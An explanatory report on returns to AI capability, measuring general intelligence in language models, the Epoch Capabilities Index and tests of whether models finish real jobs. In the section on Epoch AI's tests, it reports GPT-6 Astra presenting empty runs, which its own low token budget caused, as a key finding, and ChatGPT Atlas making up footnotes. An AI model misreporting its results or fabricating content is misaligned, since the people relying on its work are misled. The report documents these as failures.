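# Does More AI Capability Keep Paying Off? Returns at High Intelligence Levels, and How Finishing Tasks Differs from General Intelligence

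## What "returns to capability" means

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write text or code in response to requests. They read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. A model's capability is what it can do. Researchers usually summarise it with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems used to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date.

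The return to capability is the extra value that someone gains from a given increase in capability. Estimates of AI's economic value vary widely. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add roughly 0.9–1.6% to GDP in total over a decade, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who thinks it could bring growth of 10–20% every year. Some of that gap comes from different expectations about how far the models will improve. Much of the rest comes from different views of what improvement is worth, a subject on which people often misunderstand each other because "diminishing returns" can refer to several different curves.

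### From computing power to what buyers pay

Six quantities connect the money a developer spends with the money a customer pays: computing power (usually called "compute"), test loss, capability scores, task success, economic value and price. Each depends partly on the one before it, but one can level off while the next keeps rising.

Test loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text that it did not see during training, so lower is better. Loss falls with compute in a regular way that researchers call a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

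L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the rest of the loss by 0.70, so returns to compute diminish steeply. Going from 10^20 to 10^21 operations lowers the loss by about 0.26, while going from 10^24 to 10^25 lowers it by about 0.06 and takes ten thousand times as much extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even a company whose training budget grows 3.6-fold every year will end up with models that have little advantage over one trained on a fixed budget of $1,000, because better chips and algorithms help both and the gap in loss eventually shrinks.

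People want low loss for the capabilities it brings, but the relationship between loss and capability is less regular. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have equal capabilities. Predicting which capabilities a given loss will bring is much harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 test tasks from an earlier study and found that on only 18 of them (39%) did scores improve smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers set up a test. For example, one question-answering benchmark gave an erratic curve in one study and a smooth one in another.

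An older estimate comes from *Scaling AI*, a 2023 report by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, which looked at how often AI-written computer programs passed their tests. Raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. On the same trend, a billion dollars would reach about 80% and a trillion only 90%. These figures assume that only compute changes. By the time the report was published, record pass rates had already exceeded them because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

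Overall capability scores show no such flattening over time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, finds that the top score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. The linear trend doesn't prove that returns to compute are constant, because spending rose over the same years. It is still relevant to the argument of Gundlach and colleagues, who assume that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. They say they are uncertain whether their result holds for newer training methods, in which models learn from trial and error or from text they have generated.

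Models with similar capability scores can also differ in how often they complete a task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached and had them keep a running total as the words came up. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, so a one-step benchmark would have shown almost no difference between them, but larger models kept the total correct for many more steps.

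How much economic value task success produces depends on who does the work and how. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, most with help from one of 13 models. Expert graders also marked what the models produced alone on the analytical tasks. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised those unaided grades by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, and the best models scored above 6. People working with the same models scored about 4.35 whichever model they used, improving the weak models' output but making the strong models' output worse. Stronger models did save them time, about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The participants used a plain chat window, so stronger models may still improve quality in systems that do the whole job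 with little human editing.

The slope also varies by occupation. An earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that a tenfold increase in compute made 300 translators 12.3% faster in an experiment. Wan and colleagues compared ten models on 40 kinds of work activity and found that strong and weak models differed most at instructing and advising and generally differed least at record-keeping. They also estimate that people make little use of Anthropic's Claude models for 79% of the tasks on which AI could save substantial time, so low use alone can make value lag behind capability.

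Price, the last link in the chain, can fall even as value rises. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the essay *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. If several sellers offer similar models, a customer may gain a great deal from one and pay very little for it.

### Compute and capability, one user and the economy

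Altman's essay also shows why returns to compute and returns to capability need separate names. He says a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it, so returns to compute diminish sharply. But he describes the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence as "super-exponential", and concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

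The two claims are consistent, and the return on additional compute depends on the one about value. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds one point of capability. If each point multiplies value by ten, value grows in proportion to compute, and the last dollar earns as much as the first. If each point only doubles value, ten times the spending yields twice the value, even though the scaling law is the same. Altman supports the claim about falling prices with figures for two OpenAI models. He gives no data for the claim about value, which would justify the investment OpenAI depends on.

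A return for one user also differs from a return for the whole economy. Merali's figures from the 2025 trial allow a rough conversion. AI raised the participants' base earnings per minute by 81.3%, and each year of model progress cut task time by a further 8%. Five more years at that rate would bring the gain to 1.813 / 0.92^5 − 1, or about 175%. But Merali takes only 19.9% of tasks in the economy to be open to AI, and labour to make up 57% of their cost. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.751 × 0.199 × 0.57, or about 20% for the economy over a decade. The same forecast therefore implies that a worker's output nearly triples and that the economy grows by about an extra 2% a year. The calculation assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, and it ignores shortages of other inputs, such as equipment, that could limit the total gain.

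### Flat, diminishing and threshold returns

Returns are diminishing when each further point of capability adds some value, but less than the point before. They are flat when a further point adds almost no value. A better model can still be worth paying more for when returns are diminishing, but not when they are flat.

Threshold returns arise when work is useless below a certain level of quality or reliability. A contract review that misses one in five serious clauses may be worth nothing, since a lawyer has to reread the whole contract. As an illustration, an imaginary firm has five tasks that it could hand to an AI model, and the model's capability is measured on an invented scale from 0 to 100.

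| Task | Capability needed | Value per year | Total value at this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting email | 20 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Checking invoices | 35 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Reviewing contracts | 50 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Fixing software | 65 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Designing a chip | 95 | $2,000,000 | $2,300,000 |

If the firm buys a better model each year, first at 65 points, then 75, 85 and 94, its total stays at $300,000 throughout. One more point of capability would bring in $2 million, but someone who plotted those four years would draw a horizontal line and might well advise the firm to stop upgrading.

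A second firm could have the same work except for the chip. Its record from 65 to 94 points would be identical, but its line would stay flat after that. So neither the flat stretch so far nor the four past jumps show whether a fifth is coming. The only way to tell the two firms apart is to know which tasks lie ahead and what they require.

When many buyers have different capability thresholds, the seller of a model sees demand rise smoothly even though each buyer's gain comes in a single jump. If 1,000 firms would each gain $60,000 from contract review, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 40 and 60, each additional point of capability in that range adds 50 firms and $3 million in gains. One customer's honest report that the last three models made no difference is therefore weak evidence about total demand.

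In real work, unlike in the table, extra capability can do harm. Rui Yang Teo (2026), in *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, describes controlled tests of a system for handling supplier invoices in which the most capable and most expensive configuration performed worst. Teo, writing for the World Economic Forum, advises matching models to the task and testing a system's components together.

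### When is a model good enough?

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) argues for stopping short of the frontier. He borrows a parable from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. By the mid-1960s, airliners had been getting faster for years, and Boeing treated the 747 as a side project next to its supersonic aircraft. About sixty years later, airliners still look like the 747. Supersonic flight worked, but halving Atlantic crossing times was not worth the cost and noise.

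Raffel sees the same pattern forming in AI. Training costs rise about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the compute needed for any fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months. A given level of capability therefore gets cheaper over time, and for many uses an older level is enough. Someone who wants a taco recipe gains little from a model that can settle open conjectures in mathematics. Raffel also points to open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output) anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Some small ones, with the right software around them, reportedly come close to the coding ability of late-2025 frontier models. In the table's terms, good tools lower the threshold, so a model with 55 points can do a job that used to need 65.

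One of Raffel's examples comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a simple fault in a user interface. Fable built a framework for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better, but that is a conjecture about one case, and Fable did fix the fault. The airliner parable is also an imperfect comparison, because an airline pays for supersonic speed on every flight, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users. Only the higher cost of running a large model recurs with each use.

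The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Just pick the smarter model*, replies to the whole school of thought that existing models are smart enough. Buyers, Goedecke argues, should nearly always take the smartest model they can afford, because they do not know what their problems are. A company may think that it has a bug in its sign-up page. Underneath, the database may be too small, parts of the code may work only by accident, and the site may be losing sign-ups that nobody has noticed. A model just capable enough to fix the visible bug leaves the rest in place. Goedecke adds that intelligence differs in quality and not just in quantity: a small team of excellent engineers finds solutions that a crowd of average ones would never see, however long they had. (Goedecke also thinks that strong models often cost less per solved problem.)

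This exposes a weakness in the case for "good enough", which takes the list of tasks as given. If the firm in the table believes it is buying invoice checking at 35 points when its real problem is faulty accounting software at 65, it will judge the cheaper model adequate and never learn what it missed. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the loss either, since they state the problem in advance. However, Goedecke's evidence is personal experience in software, a field full of hidden problems, and the essay does not measure how often a stronger model finds something valuable that a weaker one overlooks. Goedecke also makes an exception for batch data processing and large, purely mechanical rewrites. Raffel doubts the benefit of better models mainly in areas where current ones already help a good deal, so the two disagree less about whether sorting email needs a better model than about how much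 of a buyer's work is like sorting email.

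## Measuring general intelligence in AI models

Researchers use "general intelligence" for at least two properties. One is a common factor in performance across subjects. If the models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in coding, science and general knowledge, a single number can summarise much of the difference between them. The other is the ability to learn, measured by how little practice a system needs to become good at something new. A model could score highly on the common factor and still need a lot of practice to learn something new, for instance if its developers trained it on huge amounts of material from every subject.

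### A common factor behind many test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one kind of mental test tended to score well on others. He proposed that a single underlying ability, which he called *g*, explained the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one statistical dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores. Researchers can run the same analysis on language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

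The calculation starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. The next step is to work out the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two benchmarks rise and fall in perfect step from model to model, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. With three imaginary benchmarks, the correlation matrix might look like this:

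| | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Science | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its weights form an eigenvector of the matrix, and its variance is the matching eigenvalue. Here each of the three weights is 0.577, and the eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The three rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 3, so the component accounts for 2.6 / 3, or 87%, of it. A model's general score is the weighted sum of its three results.

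A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the component, which in this example is 0.577 × √2.6, or 0.93. Some papers, including Krakauer's, instead report the weight (here 0.577) as the loading, so a low figure in one paper can mean the same as a high figure in another. Even random numbers have a largest component, so the analyst also needs to check whether a component could be due to chance. In parallel analysis, the analyst shuffles each column many times, repeats the calculation each time, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled data.

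*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied a method closely related to this one to 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58% (0.76 squared) of the variance on each.

The same paper also shows that a model can rank high on such a general factor and still fail at something most people find easy. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests designed for people: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, but the correlation for the picture version of the pattern test alone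 was only 0.09. On the hard picture version of the box search, several models scored near zero even with a full record of their earlier moves, while people averaged 0.878 without one. Adding text to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989, although the text contained no new information.

Krakauer tracked the factor over time, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. For these 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Part of that share arises because later models generally score higher on every benchmark, which makes the benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the share fell to 77%, and all ten pairwise correlations were still positive.

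The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the share of variance the component accounted for, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the next six months. In the first period, most developers were building larger versions of similar designs. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation, as developers adopted different designs and trained some models specifically for code. However, each figure comes from only seven models, and the drop could also be due to higher scores, which rose from an average of 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores approach the top of a benchmark, the real differences between models shrink and noise makes up more of the remaining variation, so correlations can fall even without specialisation. For the period after September 2024, Krakauer has only four models with the necessary scores, too few to test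 whether a second factor has appeared.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills. After subtracting the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, but the subtraction itself produces most of this effect. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, subtracting the component leaves each model with five remainders that add up to almost zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one on another. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The pattern among the remainders is more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (+0.59) and school arithmetic correlated with coding (+0.53), which suggests that narrower groups of skills exist beneath the general one.

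### What the correlations can show about a cause

For more than a century, psychologists have argued about what *g* is, because different mechanisms can produce the same correlations between test scores. Spearman thought of it as something real, a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on many small, independent abilities, so two tests would correlate because they shared some of them. Others think separate abilities help each other develop.

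Language models' scores on different tests may also correlate for other reasons. Developers train the models on overlapping collections of internet text and know which benchmarks customers will look at. A company with more computing power usually improves its models in every subject, so mathematics and coding scores would correlate across models even if the two skills used entirely separate machinery inside a model. Krakauer cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance and preferred to call it "achievement" rather than intelligence.

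Because scores on different benchmarks are correlated, a model's results on existing benchmarks are a good guide to its result on a new benchmark of a similar kind, whatever causes the correlation. But the correlations can't show that improving a model at mathematics will make it better at law. To test that, researchers would have to change one ability and measure what happened to the others.

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied this using open-weight models' scores on 19 difficult reasoning tasks. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size, measured in parameters, accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a stand-in for size.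 Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

But developers build larger models because size tends to improve performance, so size may be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative to it. About half of the variation in the factor is also unrelated to size. Another of Kearns's results is harder to reconcile with a single factor. When Kearns converted the scores from percentages to a logistic scale, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom, the dominant factor split into two, with 41% and 37% of the shared variance. The split was much the same when Kearns added model size to the analysis, so the change of scale seems to have caused it. Whether the analysis found one main dimension of ability or two therefore depended partly on how the scores were scaled.

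*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger sample of over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard for open-weight models. It also found a strong general factor that rises with model size. Larger models did better on a knowledge-heavy benchmark than the general factor predicted, but not on a test of following precise instructions, where fine-tuning mattered far more. The paper then ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for who had submitted each model and how its developers had tuned it. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of that group remained in the top 10%. The general factor is much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ordering the strongest. Many entries on that leaderboard are variants of the same few models, so the order may be more stable among frontier models from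 different companies.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet, who also argues that intelligence has an upper limit, objects to using any collection of test scores as a measure of intelligence. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that scores measure skill, and that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it enough training data. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its starting knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Suppose two chess programs play equally well, but one learned from a thousand games and the other from ten million. If both started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but a match between them wouldn't show this difference.

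Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to put this definition into practice. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player uses as well as whether it finishes, because a player that needs fewer actions has learned more from each one. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

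Frontier models scored close to zero at first, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.2%. On 3 September, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra and reported a score of 99.9%. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, singled this out as the most impressive of the new model's results.

Part of the jump came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down, and its best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. Changing the harness made a bigger difference than changing the amount of reasoning. Across the reasoning-effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and were at least 96.7% on the other, even at the "none" setting.

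The harness also complicates comparisons with earlier models. According to the Hacker News user intenex, a scorecard listed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8% but gave an estimate of about 30% with the better harness. If that estimate is right, a good part of Sol's apparent lack of intelligence was due to missing memory between turns. The rest of the gain, from about 30% to Astra's 99.9%, would still be very large for one new model.

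ARC Prize's action counts are strong evidence that the progress is real. With the better harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It invented a compact notation for each game to keep track of objects, rules and plans. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it began to solve the games.

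This also helps explain why scores rose so quickly. If a model either understands a game or doesn't, a moderate improvement in its ability to work out rules can take it from solving almost no games to solving almost all of them. The sudden rise is then partly due to the test itself, as with threshold tasks, where a model's work is worthless until it can do the task properly.

Counting actions is also an incomplete measure by Chollet's own definition. It captures the experience a model gets inside a game but leaves out what the model learned in training, which may have included many similar games. People also bring a lifetime of experience, though of a different kind. Astra's result shows that it can learn unfamiliar games of this type faster than a typical person, but not how much training that ability required or how well it carries over to situations with vague goals and changing rules.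 ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but doesn't claim that it has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear endings.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many of them together, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method that educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

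expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and an earlier ARC-AGI test, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A model with an ECI score of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

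Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. The benchmarks can be compared because they have models in common. If the same models score lower on one benchmark than on another, the first is probably harder, and a good score on it is evidence of a higher C. Using a single value of C for each model assumes that there is a general factor, so the index doesn't test whether one exists.

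The formula gives another way to judge how fast models mastered ARC-AGI-3. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, rising from 0.3% to 99.9% would require a gain of about 60 ECI points, which would take more than four years at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Even reaching the 62.7% from the standard harness would require about 30 points, or two years of progress, but models did it in six months. Either ARC-AGI-3 has a far steeper slope than its predecessor, or models improved at this kind of game much faster than they improved in general.

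*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) tried both models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the organisation's standard for an employee.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra's score most likely rose to 169 because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can change a model's score even if its own results stay the same. New benchmark results for Astra could also have contributed.

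Scores at the top are especially easy to move because of how Epoch AI sets the scale. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model in relation to those two:

ECI = 150 + 20 × (raw capability − GPT-5's) / (GPT-5's − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's)

If new data made the raw gap between the two anchor models 16% smaller and changed nothing else, GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5 would grow from 16 points to 19, raising its score from 166 to 169. The three-point revision was larger than the two-point lead over Fable 5.1 that Lee reported, and equal to about eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace. Comparisons are therefore safest between scores from the same fit. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by five points in the November figures, but using Astra's older score would make the lead eight.

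Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from benchmarks in one field. In Lee's figures, Astra gets 170 for mathematics, which means its mathematics results match those expected of a model with a general score of 170. Astra gets 164 for software, while Fable 5.1 gets 167 despite its lower general score, so the general index ranks the two models in the wrong order for a buyer who only wants help with software.

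### An index without a natural unit

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 140 to 150 is in theory as impressive as one from 100 to 110. In the formula, equal increases in score multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. For the ARC-AGI test, which has a slope of 0.21, every ten points multiply the odds by about 8.

This is a reasonable convention, but other scales fit the data equally well. Any function g that always increases can give each model a new score, S = g(C). If the formula then uses the inverse of g to turn S back into C, it predicts exactly the same benchmark results. The new scale keeps the models in the same order but can change the distances between them completely, so benchmark scores alone can't show which distances are right.

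Researchers can instead measure capability by the length of task that a model can finish, or by its percentage score on a single benchmark. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the task length measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The table below applies both measures to an imaginary buyer who gains $10,000 a year from every five ECI points. The task lengths start from an invented figure of one hour, and the benchmark scores come from the formula for ARC-AGI.

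| ECI | Task length | Benchmark score | Value per year | Gain per extra hour | Gain per extra percentage point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 1 hour | 72.4% | $100,000 | – | – |
| 155 | 2 hours | 88.2% | $110,000 | $10,000 | about $630 |
| 160 | 4 hours | 95.5% | $120,000 | $5,000 | about $1,370 |
| 165 | 8 hours | 98.4% | $130,000 | $2,500 | about $3,500 |
| 170 | 16 hours | 99.4% | $140,000 | $1,250 | about $9,600 |

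For the same models and the same buyer, the shape of the returns depends on how capability is measured. The buyer gains the same value from each additional ECI point. Plotted against task length, value flattens out, because the last eight hours of task length add no more than the first extra hour did. Plotted against the benchmark score, value rises steeply at the end, because the last percentage point is worth about 15 times as much as one near the beginning.

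How fast progress looks also depends on the scale. A gain of 14 ECI points a year is a straight line on Epoch AI's scale, but if five points still meant a doubling of task length, it would be a sevenfold increase in task length every year. Scoring rules within a benchmark matter too. GPT-6 Astra made a large jump on a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Astra's accuracy rose only modestly, but its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, so a test that counted only correct answers would have shown a much smaller improvement.

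Anyone who claims that returns are flat or diminishing therefore has to specify the scale, such as value per ECI point, per doubling of task length, per percentage point on a certain test, or per dollar. The difference in value between two models doesn't depend on the scale, so a better model that adds nothing for a buyer adds nothing on any scale. The buyer in the table gains $10,000 a year by moving from the model at 165 to the one at 170, and should switch if the better model costs less than $10,000 a year more.

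## Measuring whether a model can finish a job

Unlike the buyer in the last table, most buyers don't know what five more ECI points are worth, because the ECI comes from test problems and they want finished work. Task completion means finishing a whole piece of work to the standard its user requires. If a lawyer has to redo a model's contract review, the model hasn't completed the task, even if it got most of the clauses right.

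Tests of task completion usually differ from a general score on five points:

| | General score | Test of task completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit tested | Many separate problems, merged into one number | A whole piece of work, such as a report, a drawing or a working program |
| Standard of success | The answer is correct, often according to an automatic check | Someone who needs the work would accept it |
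| Context supplied | The question contains nearly everything the model needs | The model has to find what matters in files, examples and instructions |
| Choice of tasks | Problems that are easy to mark and that separate models | Work that employers or clients pay for |
| Partial credit | Each correct answer raises the score | Often none |

In software, the same code can meet one of the two standards of success and fail the other. Most coding benchmarks run automatic tests that check whether a program behaves correctly. METR (2025) compared the results of such tests with the judgments of reviewers, who decided whether a project could merge an AI agent's code (add it to the shared program) without much further work. The reviewers looked for faults in the core function. They also looked for missing tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and generally low quality, all of which can occur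 in code that behaves correctly.

The choice of tasks also affects what a rising score means. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematics and coding account for 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs. A model could therefore improve greatly on many benchmarks without becoming much more useful to most workers.

The two kinds of measurement overlap. The general index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine evaluations, some of which now consist of workplace tasks. Completing a task also differs from doing a job. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which Mollick defines as a system that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick points out that this definition leaves out most actual jobs,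 because using a computer is only one part of them.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, has also tested models on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the first attempt, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks in February 2026. Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site ran, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds and still preferred to rewrite the article from scratch. The last task, which Ho considered grunt work, was to copy a finished article into two publishing systems. ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text into one of them but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5–10% chance of managing each task by the end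 of 2026 and expected the odds to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on a larger version of this test from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It got one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch AI then marked the results against a rubric of the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet.

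Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average rubric score, 65%. But Hong and colleagues say that if a person had submitted the same work, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. They also warn against taking the score to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have earned their points on the easier requirements.

Two of the failures show how a piece of work can meet many requirements and still be unusable. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. That conclusion was wrong, so better writing or tidier code would not have made the experiment usable. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but it produced a chart so crowded that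 readers would have struggled to find the point. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

Epoch AI originally included a simple chart-making task in its test, but dropped it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. This is the clearest case in the exercise of a model crossing a threshold, and it does not appear in the results. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing every task on the test even as they take over more of the work. The number of tasks removed would then be a better measure of progress than the average score on those that remain.

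When Hong repeated the exercise in November, all six models fell short of the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on the ECI. Fable 5.2 had raised the ECI record by about four months' worth of progress, but the result of the exercise did not change. We can't tell from that result how close the next threshold is, just as we couldn't from the imaginary firm's flat years.

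Epoch AI's test is realistic for Epoch AI, but it covers few tasks, and the organisation marked them by its own standards. Another employer might have lower standards or need different work. In these respects the test resembles what AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* calls open-world evaluation, which uses long, messy tasks in real settings, such as building a compiler or running a small office shop. Such evaluations have small samples and often need people to step in, but researchers can read the agent's logs to find out why it failed, whereas an automated benchmark may record only the failure. On such a benchmark, an agent that gets stuck on a website's CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, scores zero even if it could have done the task itself.

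### What a partial score is worth

A model's rubric score can rise a long way before the model finishes many jobs, and then a small further rise can let it finish a lot more. This happens, for example, when each job has 20 essential requirements and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Average rubric score | Chance of meeting all 20 requirements |
| --- | --- |
| 65% | 0.02% |
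| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The 25 points from 65% to 90% bring only 12 finished jobs in every 100 attempts. The next nine points bring another 70. If progress on the rubric slowed down near the top, as it often does on benchmarks, the number of finished jobs could be rising fastest at exactly that time. (The same arithmetic applies to the successive steps of a long task.)

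Failures in real work are not independent, however. Astra's token budget may well have caused it to miss several requirements at once. For the same average score, more attempts succeed completely when the failures are concentrated in a few bad ones, so the true curve is probably less steep. Requirements also differ in importance. A client might overlook a clumsy heading but not a wrong total.

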